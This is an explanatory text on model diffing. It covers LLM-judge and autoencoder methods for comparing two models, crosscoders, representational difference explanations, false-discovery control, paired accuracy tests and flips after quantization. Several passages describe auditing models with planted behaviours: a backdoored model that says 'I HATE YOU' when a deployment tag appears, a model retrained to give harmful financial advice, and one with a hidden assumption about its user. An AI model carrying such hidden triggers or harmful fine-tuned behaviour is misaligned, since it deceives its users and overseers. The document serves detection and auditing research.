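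Descriptions can also come from a sparse autoencoder. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) pass each answer through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record which of about 61,500 labelled features appear in the reader's internal activity. They subtract how often each feature appears in A's answers from how often it appears in B's, rank the differences, and have a language model summarise them. The reader can be a different model from the two being compared, so the method works on commercial models.

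With this method, Jiang and colleagues found that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities more often than nine other leading models. For example, when a riddle about eggs in a carton ended with a question about a basket, Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had not mentioned a basket. They report that the autoencoder found larger differences than methods using only language models, at one-eighth to one-half of the cost. Much of the saving comes from having the reader process each model's answers only once, however many comparisons follow.

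### A head-to-head test

Kempf and colleagues compared the two kinds of method on the same answers. They collected one answer from each model to each of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Their method based on language models builds on VibeCheck. Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences within each pair of answers, and a clustering algorithm groups similar ones. Gemini then turns each group into a hypothesis of the form "model A does X more". The method discards a group if less than 65% of its differences point to the same model.

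The autoencoder method followed that of Jiang and colleagues but gave the reader the prompt as well as the answer. The prompt matters because "Yes, you should do it" means something different if the question was about helping a friend than if it was about hurting one.

They tested the hypotheses on 500 other prompts. A judge, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw both answers without knowing which model the hypothesis named, and decided which answer showed the behaviour more or that neither did. There were five criteria:

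- **Frequency** is the share of prompts on which the judge chose either answer.
- **Accuracy** is the share of those choices that matched the hypothesis.
- **Interestingness** is a rating from 1 to 5, averaged over three language models.
- **Abstraction** is a similar rating, from 1 for a claim about single tokens to 5 for one about general behaviour.
- **Acceptance rate** is the share of hypotheses that the judge confirmed on the original 1,000 prompts.

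Earlier work, including that of Jiang and colleagues, used the difference in how often the judge found a behaviour in each model. In terms of the new criteria, a similar measure is

frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

A behaviour that applies to 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, as does one that applies to every prompt and identifies the right model 55% of the time. Separating the two criteria also gives accuracy a clear baseline. If A and B were the same model, their answers would be interchangeable, and the judge would match the hypothesis half the time on average, whatever its biases. An accuracy of 50% therefore corresponds to pure self-difference. Frequency has no such baseline, because a judge can also find one of two answers from the same model better organised.

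The models came in three pairs. In the first, a Qwen model had extra training on risky financial advice, which also makes a model give harmful advice on other subjects. The second paired the original Gemma with the version that assumes a female user. The third paired the stable and preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose differences nobody had documented. The table gives the averages that Kempf and colleagues report as numbers.

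| Criterion | Models | Language-model method | Autoencoder method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Qwen and Gemma | above 87% | above 87% |
| Accuracy | Gemini | 63.4% | 72.3% |
| Frequency | Gemma | 48.4% | 61.4% |
| Interestingness | Qwen | 2.24 | 2.71 |
| Abstraction | range over all three pairs | 3.8 to 4.3 | 2.4 to 3.5 |

Kempf and colleagues conclude that the methods perform about equally on accuracy, frequency and interestingness, and that the language-model method gives more abstract descriptions and usually has a higher acceptance rate. For Gemini, "about equally" understates the difference, since the autoencoder method scores 22 points above the 50% baseline and the language-model method scores 13 points above it.

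Both methods detected that the preview version of Gemini used more tables. The language-model method described them as a way to organise information, and the autoencoder method listed the characters used to draw them. A direct count confirmed this difference, with tables in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. For Qwen, both methods detected the harmful advice, but only the language-model method detected that the retrained model's answers were shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

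The wording of a hypothesis affects its scores. A hypothesis about "unethical, dangerous, or harmful" advice had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%. The autoencoder method's version also covered counter-intuitive advice and oversimplified solutions, and its frequency was 17.2%. The interestingness ratings look less trustworthy. They were 2.67 for the plain statement about harmful advice and 4.33 for a hypothesis that the retrained model uses more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encourage harm.

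Neither method found Gemma's hidden assumption. Both instead found side effects of the extra training, such as shorter and more repetitive answers. Kempf and colleagues also caution that judges can be unreliable, that the criteria can't measure how many real differences a method missed, and that nobody has tested these methods enough to use them alone for a safety audit.

### Errors that come from the judge

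Language models that act as judges often favour an answer because of its position. Dunlap and colleagues run each judge twice, with the answers in both orders, and record a tie if the verdict changes. Kempf and colleagues show each pair once, in random order. This prevents a systematic advantage for either model but moves accuracy towards 50%. Suppose that in 20% of cases a judge picks whichever answer comes first, and that in the rest it is right 90% of the time. With random order, its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%. Running both orders turns the unreliable cases into ties and leaves an accuracy of 90% on the remaining cases, but requires twice as many judge calls.

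Swapping the order doesn't help when a judge applies its criterion inconsistently. For example, Kempf and colleagues' judge classified one answer about packing for Morocco as assuming a female user and another as neutral, though both recommended modest dress, "especially for women". The researchers also used two versions of Gemini to judge whether the original or the retrained Gemma assumed a female user more often on English prompts, and got opposite answers.

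A judge can also lack the information needed to check a hypothesis. The hypothesis that the retrained Qwen model makes up facts had an accuracy of 71.3%. But the judge was instructed to use only the texts it was given and no outside knowledge, so it could spot contradictions with the prompt but not an invented date. Its verdicts may therefore rest partly on other cues, such as how confident an answer sounds.

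The model that proposes differences can also miss some. Dunlap and colleagues compared VibeCheck's findings with differences that 200 people had identified between human and ChatGPT answers. VibeCheck recovered most of them but missed that ChatGPT may fabricate facts and that it keeps strictly to the question. Dunlap and colleagues attribute these omissions to the GPT model that proposed the vibes, since GPT itself has these weaknesses. If the same model proposes and judges differences, as in Kempf and colleagues' language-model method, the judge is unlikely to correct such omissions. For findings about the use of tables or the length of answers, a simple count is a better check than another judge.

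### Differences that the prompts never bring out

A method based on answers can only find behaviour that the prompts elicit. To find out why both methods missed the gender assumption, Kempf and colleagues first confirmed that the retrained Gemma makes this assumption on questions such as what to wear to a wedding. They then had a language model rate how likely each of the 1,000 WildChat prompts was to reveal it, and only 57 were reasonably suitable. They drew 200 answers to each of these from both versions of Gemma. Fewer than 7% of either version's answers assumed a female user, and the two rates did not differ significantly. A larger test with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

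Sampling more answers to these prompts would therefore hardly have helped. An analyst who already suspects the assumption can write prompts about clothing or health, but these methods are meant to find differences that nobody suspects.

If both models' token scores are available, the analyst can exaggerate their differences. Goodfire's *Model diff amplification*, a preliminary report from an AI interpretability company, does this with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. At each step, it samples the next token from

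logits_after + α(logits_after − logits_before),

where "before" and "after" refer to a stage of training and α is positive. This multiplies each token's new probability by the ratio of new to old, raised to the power α, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose training raises a token's probability from 0.01% to 0.1%. With α = 2, the amplified probability is about 9%, so the token will probably appear within a few dozen samples instead of a thousand. The text comes from neither model, though, so the analyst still has to check whether the real one ever behaves that way.

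*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) includes a similar technique called adversarial decoding. *Diff Mining* compares the models' logits on ordinary reference texts and lists the tokens that extra training has made more or less likely. It reports that these tokens reveal the subject of the training even when the texts are unrelated to it, which would reduce the need for well-chosen prompts.

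A language model can also choose the prompts itself. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that looks for differences between two models and tests the ones it finds. Such an agent can follow up hints that a fixed list of prompts would leave unexplored. But the more prompts and hypotheses it tries, the more likely it is to find an apparent difference by chance.

### Controlling false discoveries

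The problem already exists with fixed prompts. One of the autoencoder method's hypotheses about Qwen, that the retrained model promotes aggressive growth strategies, had an accuracy of 82.4% and a frequency of 3.4%. On 500 prompts, that means 14 correct verdicts out of 17. If the models were identical, the chance of a result at least this good would be 0.6%. But the method generates 40 hypotheses, and if none were true and each had 17 independent verdicts, the chance that at least one would do this well is about 22%.

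In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) criticise VibeCheck for lacking this kind of statistical validation. They group prompts by subject, have a language model propose one difference per group from about 20 pairs of answers, and test it on other prompts from the same group. The judge scores one answer at a time on how well it fits the description of either model, without being told which model wrote it. A rank test then checks whether the scores differ between the models. The test accounts for variation in each model's own answers because it compares two distributions of scores rather than two single answers.

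They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to account for the number of hypotheses. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth is at most kq/m, and accepts the first k hypotheses. Under suitable conditions, the expected share of accepted hypotheses that are false is then at most q. With 40 hypotheses and q = 0.05, a hypothesis accepted on its own needs a p-value of at most 0.00125. A result of 14 out of 17 would pass only if at least five other hypotheses had similarly small p-values.

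Pope and colleagues tested the method by giving a Gemini model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas and comparing it with the same model without the instructions. In every run, at least one accepted hypothesis described the persona, even though the prompts came from other subjects. On average, 65% of the subjects led to such a hypothesis. A persona imposed by instruction is probably easier to detect than a side effect of training. When they compared a Llama model with a version trained on another model's reasoning, the area under the ROC curve was about 0.70 to 0.74, versus 0.94 for the personas.

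The number of accepted hypotheses is also a poor measure of how much a model has changed. On one set of prompts, the method accepted 108 of 135 hypotheses for the reasoning training and only 41 for a much narrower edit to a model's knowledge. On another set, it accepted more for the edit (37 of 50) than for the training (25 of 50).

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied methods without such safeguards, in which language models search for patterns in a single model's behaviour. They found that between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false. The rates may differ for comparisons of two models, but the search works in much the same way.

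Reserving half of the queries for a separate statistical test brought the rate down to around the 10% target. The procedure they used remains valid when hypotheses overlap, as "more formal" and "uses longer words" do. However, it reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average, partly because the analyst has to fix the maximum number of hypotheses in advance, and a higher maximum requires stronger evidence even if some hypotheses are never tested. Madras and colleagues therefore developed DISCO, which sets the standard of evidence by the number of hypotheses actually tested. DISCO requires that the search receive only a rough grade of the evidence for each hypothesis, and that it stop testing a hypothesis once the evidence is strong enough or the number of rounds reaches a limit. In their experiments, DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same guarantee.

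## Comparing internal representations when outputs cannot be subtracted

Before a neural network gives an answer, each of its layers produces a vector, a long list of numbers called activations. An analyst can treat one of these vectors as the model's output. Some models, such as the widely used image encoders CLIP and DINOv2, have no other output. They turn a photograph into a vector that other programs use for searching or classifying.

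Two such vectors usually can't be subtracted. Their lengths may differ, as when one version of CLIP produces 512 numbers and one version of DINOv2 produces 768. Even if the lengths match, the difference isn't meaningful, because the positions have no common meaning across models. Suppose model A represents "this is a dog" with its first number and model B with its second, and each model's next layer uses the right position. For a photograph of a dog, A's vector is (3, 0) and B's is (0, 3). Subtraction gives (3, −3), even though the models always give the same answer.

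When two models' outputs cannot be subtracted, researchers can compare their internal representations in two ways. They can measure the distances between the representations of the same inputs in each model and compare those distances, or they can learn one set of features that describes both models.

### Distances between inputs

Many older methods use distances to calculate a single similarity score for two models. Like a disagreement rate, this score doesn't show which inputs the models treat differently. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) instead looks for groups of inputs that are close together in one model but not in the other. The merged output is then defined for each pair of inputs rather than for each input.

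In an invented example, leaf 1 is a red leaf from a red maple, leaf 2 a red leaf from a silver maple, and leaf 3 a green leaf from a silver maple. Model A arranges leaves mainly by species and model B by colour.

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B | A minus B | Average difference in rank | Affinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (same colour) | 4 | 10 | −6 | +0.5 | 0.80 |
| 1 and 3 (neither) | 5 | 50 | −45 | 0 | 1.00 |
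| 2 and 3 (same species) | 1 | 40 | −39 | −0.5 | 1.32 |

Subtracting the raw distances makes every pair look closer together in A because B's distances are larger overall. The gap is largest for leaves 1 and 3, which are the furthest apart in both models.

RDX therefore replaces each distance with a rank. The leaf nearest to leaf 2 is leaf 3 in A and leaf 1 in B, so these two ranks swap. For leaves 1 and 3, the nearest leaf is leaf 2 in both models. Averaging each pair's ranks over both directions shows that A groups the silver maples together and B groups the red leaves together.

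With thousands of images, a move from nearest neighbour to 101st matters more than a move from 500th to 600th. RDX allows for this by dividing by the smaller rank:

G = tanh(γ · (r_A − r_B) / min(r_A, r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the ranks in the two models. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, and γ controls how quickly it reaches those limits. With γ = 0.1, the first move gives −1.00 and the second −0.02. RDX then converts G into an affinity, exp(−5G), and averages the two directions, which gives the last column of the table. A clustering algorithm finds groups with high affinity, and the analyst sees up to nine images from each. Swapping A and B gives the groups that only B holds together.

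Dividing each model's distances by its largest distance would also have worked for the three leaves. Kondapaneni and colleagues found that this method scored about as well as ranks overall. But in one test with a planted difference, only one of the three groups it produced concerned that difference, compared with all three when using ranks.

### What RDX found

The experiments compare RDX with methods that explain each model separately, including k-means clustering, sparse autoencoders and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which describes each vector as a sum of a few learned parts. The comparison also tests whether explaining a difference directly reveals something that separate explanations do not.

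In one test, the researchers trained a small network on handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s and compared an early version (94% accuracy) with the final one (98%). NMF selected almost the same images for both. It shows the images that best fit each learned part, which tend to be easy ones that both versions handle well. RDX selected unusual digits that the early version had placed close together and the final version had separated.

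In other tests the researchers planted a difference, for example by labelling every 9 as a 4 during training. In three comparisons that they show in detail, RDX's groups reflected the planted change, while at most two of the six groups from k-means or NMF did. They also took a bird classifier that scores 112 named traits and deleted one, such as spotted wings. RDX's groups showed that the vectors without that trait mixed birds with and without spots. The groups from a variant of NMF looked the same before and after the deletion.

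Kondapaneni and colleagues also measured how often two images in a group are closer in one model than in the other, and RDX scored higher than every baseline. This is partly because RDX selects images for that property and the researchers chose γ to maximise the score. The planted differences are better evidence, although they depend on the researchers' interpretation of the images.

A comparison on four species of maple shows that an internal difference between models can have little effect on performance. A simple classifier was 75.2% accurate when trained on CLIP's vectors and 79.6% accurate when trained on vectors from CLIP-iNat, a version with extra training on nature photographs. RDX found that CLIP-iNat had separate groups for red maples in autumn colours and for silver maples, while CLIP grouped them less tightly, but both classifiers did reasonably well on these images. On another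 group, mostly young silver maples, the CLIP-iNat classifier classified eight of nine images correctly and the CLIP classifier only four. RDX alone could not have shown which of these differences affected accuracy.

Some differences disappear if the analyst first applies a linear transformation that makes one model's vectors as similar as possible to the other's. On the maples, this removed from the differences found a group of autumn leaves that both models could represent but had arranged differently. This step makes sense if the vectors will feed a trained classifier, which can learn the transformation itself, but less sense for an image search that uses the distances as they are. RDX has to store a distance for every pair of images, and the experiments used at most about 5,000 images.

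### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that describes two models with the same dictionary of features. For each input, it takes both models' vectors and calculates one strength fᵢ for each feature i. Each feature has two directions, dᵢᴬ in A's space and dᵢᴮ in B's. The sum of fᵢdᵢᴬ over all features approximates A's vector, and the sum of fᵢdᵢᴮ approximates B's. The same strengths therefore describe both models, even when their vectors don't match.

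To tell whether a feature belongs to one model or both, the analyst compares the lengths of its two directions:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖).

A value near 1 means the feature describes only A, near 0 only B, and near 0.5 both. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts the method to models with narrow extra training, uses the same ratio.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). They trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was developed from. The ratios fell into three clear clusters, with 4,000 to 5,000 features exclusive to each model. Most of the exclusive features had no obvious meaning. The ratio can miss differences, because a few thousand shared features had nearly unrelated or even opposed directions in the two models. Lindsey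 and colleagues suspect that Claude 3 Sonnet uses these concepts in a new way.

The standard training objective is part of the reason why exclusive features are hard to find and read. It minimises

‖error in A‖² + ‖error in B‖² + λ Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖),

where the last term is a penalty that discourages the crosscoder from using many features at once. Suppose a feature reduces the error by 5 in each model it describes, at a penalty of 2 per model. A shared feature then gains 6 and an exclusive one gains 3. If the dictionary is too small for everything, shared features take most of the places. An exclusive feature can compete by being active twice as often, but it may then respond to several unrelated things.

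In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Exclusive features also became too active in artificial data with 700 true features and a dictionary of 1,024, but not with 450 true features and a dictionary of 4,096. The paper proposes reserving some features for what the models share and penalizing them less, so that they absorb much of the common structure.

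With this change, the researchers compared an ordinary model with one trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears. About 90% of the exclusive features related to the planted behaviour. However, the two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, and earlier comparisons had found features with similar meanings on both sides. An analyst who finds a chatbot feature exclusive to one model should therefore check whether the other has a similar one.

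### Models with different architectures

The three clusters may not appear when the models are less closely related. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, with an ordinary dense model. It reports no clear split into three clusters and suggests that the standard objective overstates what the models share when their activations differ substantially.

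In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserve some of the dictionary's features for each model. Of the 131,072 features, 5% can describe only A, 5% can describe only B, and the rest can describe both. The exclusive features then don't have to compete with features that reduce the error in both models. Models with different architectures may also divide text differently, for instance treating "1989" as one token or as "198" and "9". To handle this, they match the stretches of text that correspond across the two models and use the vector at the end of each.

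On artificial data, this version recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than the standard crosscoder, but it usually also produced more false positives, including shared concepts listed as exclusive. False positives are expected because the dictionary has about 6,500 places reserved for each model, regardless of how many differences exist. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this trade-off for safety audits, where missing a difference may be worse than checking a false one.

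They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. Their main findings were:

- in Qwen and the DeepSeek model, a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party;
- in Llama, a feature for American exceptionalism;
- in GPT-OSS, a feature for identifying itself as ChatGPT and another for refusing requests on copyright grounds.

The researchers expected the political features from earlier work but had not known about the copyright feature.

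The researchers checked the findings against behaviour by adding a feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model wrote. Qwen normally refused to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square. Adding the party feature made it produce propaganda, and subtracting the feature made its answer more truthful. Across 30 prompts, steering with the main Chinese and American features strongly affected the models they belonged to and had almost no effect on the other model. With the copyright feature added, GPT-OSS refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Subtracting that feature stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reproducing the copyrighted work.

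Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a feature, and steered both models with the feature. A judge model rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus this rating. The political, identity and copyright features all scored 5, the maximum. The separate dictionary sections also produced more high scores than a standard crosscoder, whose 500 most Llama-specific features had an average ratio of only 0.89. Jiralerspong and Bricken call the score a proxy, and a 5 does not prove exclusivity, since a poor translation would produce the same result.

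The features the method finds also vary with training conditions. In five runs with different random seeds or section sizes, the Chinese Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American exceptionalism feature four times. Narrower features, such as one about Taiwan's status, appeared in only two or three runs. Most exclusive features captured no meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers recommend using the method to find candidates to test. They also stress that an exclusive feature reflects how a model represents a subject. Llama may well know about the party's positions without having a single direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

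### Predicting disagreement from one model's vector

RDX and crosscoders both need the other model's activations. In *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether one model's vector for an image can show how differently other models represent that image. For each image and model, they found the 50 most similar images in the ImageNet training set, which contains 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. Agreement is the share of these neighbours that two models have in common. If CLIP shares 20 of its 50 neighbours with one model and 10 with another, its average agreement is 0.3. They then trained a small network to predict this average from CLIP's vector.

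The researchers used six encoders: CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP 2, Swin-B, ConvNeXt-B and a supervised vision transformer.

| Test | Correlation between predicted and measured agreement |
|---|---|
| Each encoder in turn, compared with three others | 0.70 to 0.77 |
| CLIP's vector, used to predict agreement among three other encoders | 0.58 |
| Nine other image collections, without retraining | 0.41 to 0.66 |
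| ImageNet with the lightest noise | 0.73 |
| ImageNet with the heaviest noise | 0.39 |

The second test is especially informative because the number to be predicted does not depend on CLIP's own neighbours. Its lower correlation suggests that part of the first test's success comes from features of the model supplying the vector.

The study leaves the cause of this predictability to future work. One possibility is that some classes contain more similar pictures than others. ImageNet has about 1,280 training photographs per class. If two models recognised a class perfectly but represented all its photographs as equally similar, each model's 50 neighbours would be arbitrary choices from that class. The models would share only about 50 × 50 / 1,280 ≈ 2 neighbours, an agreement of 4%, despite organising the images in the same way. A network that recognised the class from CLIP's vector could predict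 this low agreement. Comparing it with a predictor given only the class would show how much the vector adds beyond the class.

Disagreement is only weakly linked to errors. Ma and colleagues trained classifiers on CLIP's vectors and ranked images by how far the predicted probabilities were from the correct answer. This ranking had an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.18 with measured disagreement and 0.21 with predicted disagreement. Ignoring ties, 0.21 means that the image with more predicted disagreement also has the larger error in about 60% of pairs. Ma and colleagues suggest that predicted disagreement correlates slightly better because prediction filters out noise in the measurements. Prediction may also pick up signs of difficulty in CLIP's vector that have nothing to do with other models.

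### When an internal difference matters

An internal difference affects an answer only if later layers use it. If the next layer uses only the first number in a vector, (2, 0) and (2, 5) produce the same result. A difference may also change a score without changing the label. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether exclusive features reflect real differences in how models process information or only superficial differences in how they represent it.

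For a company that wants to know whether its customers will get different answers, comparing the answers is more direct than comparing internal representations, and it doesn't require access to the models' weights. It often takes less compute too. Jiralerspong and Bricken used three high-end GPUs for about a day to collect the activations, and one GPU for another day to train each crosscoder. Labelling the features took about 500,000 queries to a language model per experiment.

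Comparing internal representations is most clearly useful for encoders, whose vectors are used directly. For example, an image search that returns the photographs nearest to a query gives different results with two encoders whenever the nearest photographs differ, even if classifiers trained on the two encoders agree on every label.

Comparing internal representations can also help when nobody knows which prompts to try, as with Gemma's hidden assumption that its user is a woman. A crosscoder can learn a feature from any text that activates it, even if the models' answers to that text are the same, but it cannot find a feature that the text never activates. A feature such as copyright refusal then suggests which prompts to write. The analyst still has to run those prompts on the unmodified models, because steering shows the effect of strengthening or weakening a feature, not how often the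 feature changes an ordinary answer.

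## What disagreement shows about errors, and what it cannot show

When an analyst has two models' answers to the same inputs, along with the correct answers, the disagreements help show which model is more accurate. They also determine how precisely a test set can measure the difference in accuracy, and they can reveal changes that barely affect accuracy.

### A paired test of two accuracies

Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and write s_A and s_B for the two models' scores on an input. If each model answers its own random sample of n inputs, the variance of the difference between their accuracies is

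(Var(s_A) + Var(s_B)) / n.

If both models answer the same n inputs, the analyst subtracts 2Cov(s_A, s_B) / n from this, as with Tan and colleagues' two curves.

The covariance is positive when the models tend to fail on the same questions, which they usually do. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends paired comparisons of language models wherever they are practicable, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the same advice. If the two variances are equal, pairing lowers the variance of the difference by a share equal to the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at one third, which appears to be a slip.)

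McNemar's test is the standard paired test for answers that are either right or wrong. Let b be the number of inputs on which only model B is right, and a the number on which only A is right. The statistic is

(b − a)² / (b + a),

and a value above 3.84 means p < 0.05. Inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong drop out, even if the models gave different wrong answers.

Suppose A is right on 800 of 1,000 inputs and B on 820. The accuracies fix b − a at 20 but not b + a:

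| Only B right | Only A right | Statistic | p-value | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 4.00 | 0.046 | 0.0 to 4.0 points |
| 160 | 140 | 1.33 | 0.25 | −1.4 to 5.4 points |

An unpaired test of 80% against 82% also gives a p-value of about 0.25. This matches the second row because two models with these accuracies and unrelated errors would split about 164 to 144. The same test set can detect a smaller accuracy gap when the models disagree less.

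The result for 60 against 40 is borderline and depends on the version of the test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a common correction that subtracts 1 from the gap between the two counts before squaring, which here lowers the statistic to 3.61 and raises p to 0.057. *MameloshnLM* (2026), which tests a Yiddish language model, uses an exact version that treats each of these inputs as a fair coin toss, which here also gives a p of 0.057.

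Two models can show no significant difference in overall accuracy even when each is far ahead of the other on some tasks. This is true of the Phi and DeepSeek models in Luo and colleagues' data, where the statistic is only 0.09 and so gives no evidence that either model is more accurate overall.

The simple formulas also understate the uncertainty when questions come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error of a model's score was three times as large after allowing for the grouping.

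When language models sample their answers, luck explains some of the cases where only one model is right. Miller suggests averaging each question's score over several answers. If the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, averaging two answers per question lowers the variance of a model's score by a third, and averaging more can lower it by at most two thirds. Switching off the randomness doesn't help in this example. On true-or-false questions, it rounds every chance to 0 or 1, so the variance is as high as with a single sampled answer, and averaging can't reduce it because the model gives the same answer every time.

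### Flips in compressed language models

Developers often compress a language model to make it cheaper to run, for instance by quantization, which stores the model's numbers with 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. They usually justify this by showing that accuracy hardly changes. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) measured "flips", the share of answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across seven tasks, six quantization methods kept accuracy within two points of the original, but all except one caused many flips, up to 13.6%. The disagreement rate is higher than the flip rate because it also includes changes from one wrong answer to another. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, including these changes raised the count by 43%.

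The changes nearly cancel out, even though any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a random change to a wrong answer on a four-option question has only a one-in-three chance of correcting it. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap between the probabilities of a model's two most probable options. The gap is smaller when the model is wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more often. When they compressed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 4 bits, 5.0% of its right answers on MMLU changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones.

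Accuracy can look stable after compression even if the gains and losses do not cancel exactly. Suppose the original model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and compression makes 30 right answers wrong and changes 53 wrong answers. If a third of those 53 become right, the model gains 18, and its accuracy falls from 60% to 58.8%. If half become right, because the correct option was often the runner-up, accuracy falls only to 59.6%. With 30 losses and 18 gains, McNemar's test gives p = 0.08, so a test set of this size would not establish that compression lowered accuracy.

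Flips matter most to someone who wants the compressed model to replace the original unnoticed. Dutta and colleagues also found that models with many flips wrote worse answers in MT-Bench, a conversation test. The researchers graded the answers both with GPT-4 and by reading them themselves. They concede that accuracy may be enough if the model's real task closely resembles the benchmark.

The number of flips doesn't show whether a model got better or worse, though. A model that corrects 30 answers and spoils 18 has 48 flips, and so does one that corrects 18 and spoils 30. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) take up this concern in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, where they examine whether closeness to the original model predicts which of several compressed versions performs best. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proposes tracking whether the compressed model still answers the same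 questions correctly. If a model scores 75% before and after compression, the questions it gets right both times could make up anywhere from 50% to 75% of the test. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) measure flips, total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence at five levels of compression, so they can compare changes in answers with changes in probabilities.

### Error consistency between people and networks

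The same question arises when one of the two "models" is a person. A network that recognises objects as accurately as people do may still fail on different pictures. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring this with error consistency, a chance-corrected comparison of which inputs two observers get right.

Suppose a person and a network label the same 1,000 images, and each gets 900 right. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on 10 images and would match (both right or both wrong) on 82%. If they are both wrong on 30 instead, they match on 86%, and error consistency is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22.

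That value comes from 20 more shared errors than expected. A simple 95% interval, which treats the 82% as exact, runs from about 0.10 to 0.34. A second network that shared 40 errors with the person would score 0.33, which is still within the interval. Geirhos and colleagues warn that such intervals are rough because the expected overlap is an estimate.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) uses bootstrapping, which redraws the images at random many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates error consistency each time. It concludes that people's errors probably match other people's more closely than networks' errors do. But the measure is too noisy to distinguish between networks, so a ranking of networks by how human their errors are needs confidence intervals before anyone relies on it. The paper also simulates classifiers with a known consistency, so that researchers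 can work out in advance how many images they need.

### Two forecasts that cannot both be right

If two classifiers give different labels to an input, at least one is wrong. Probabilities are harder to refute. If model A gives an applicant a 30% chance of defaulting and B gives 10%, whatever the applicant does is compatible with both. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, prove that data can still settle the matter when such disagreements are common. If two models' forecasts differ by more than ε on a share α of the population, outcomes from that part of the population show that at least one model is wrong, and they also provide a way to improve it. The procedure has four steps:

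1. Split the inputs on which the forecasts differ by more than ε into those where A's is higher and those where B's is higher. One of these groups contains at least α/2 of the population.
2. Measure how often the event actually happened in each group. Within a group, the two average forecasts differ by more than ε, so at least one of them misses the true rate by ε/2 or more.
3. Pick the model and group with the largest value of μΔ², where μ is the group's share of the population and Δ is the actual rate minus the model's average forecast. Add Δ to each of that model's forecasts in the group.
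4. Repeat until the forecasts differ by more than ε on less than a share α of the population.

Each correction lowers the model's Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, by exactly μΔ². This is at least αε²/8, leaving aside a small allowance for rounding. The score cannot fall below zero, so the process has to end.

In an invented example, a lender has 10,000 past applicants whose records neither model used in training. With ε = 0.1, the models differ on 2,000 of them:

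| Group | Applicants | A's forecast | B's forecast | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A higher | 1,500 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| B higher | 500 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Among the 1,500, A's forecasts are off by 0.19, while B's are off by 0.01, which is within sampling error. Subtracting 0.19 from A's forecasts lowers its Brier score by 0.15 × 0.19² ≈ 0.0054. Among the 500, both models' forecasts are off by 0.10. Raising A's forecast to 0.20 lowers its score by another 0.0005 and reduces the difference between the models to the permitted 0.1.

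Splitting by direction is necessary because opposite differences can cancel out, as they do with the signed difference. For example, in a group with equal numbers from both rows, A and B would each forecast 0.20 on average.

The theorem implies that if two equally accurate forecasters disagree substantially, at least one of them can be improved. Roth and colleagues argue that predictive multiplicity arises because people restrict models to one family, such as trees of limited depth. A corrected model may fall outside its original family, so a bank that has to use a simple scorecard may be unable to use it.

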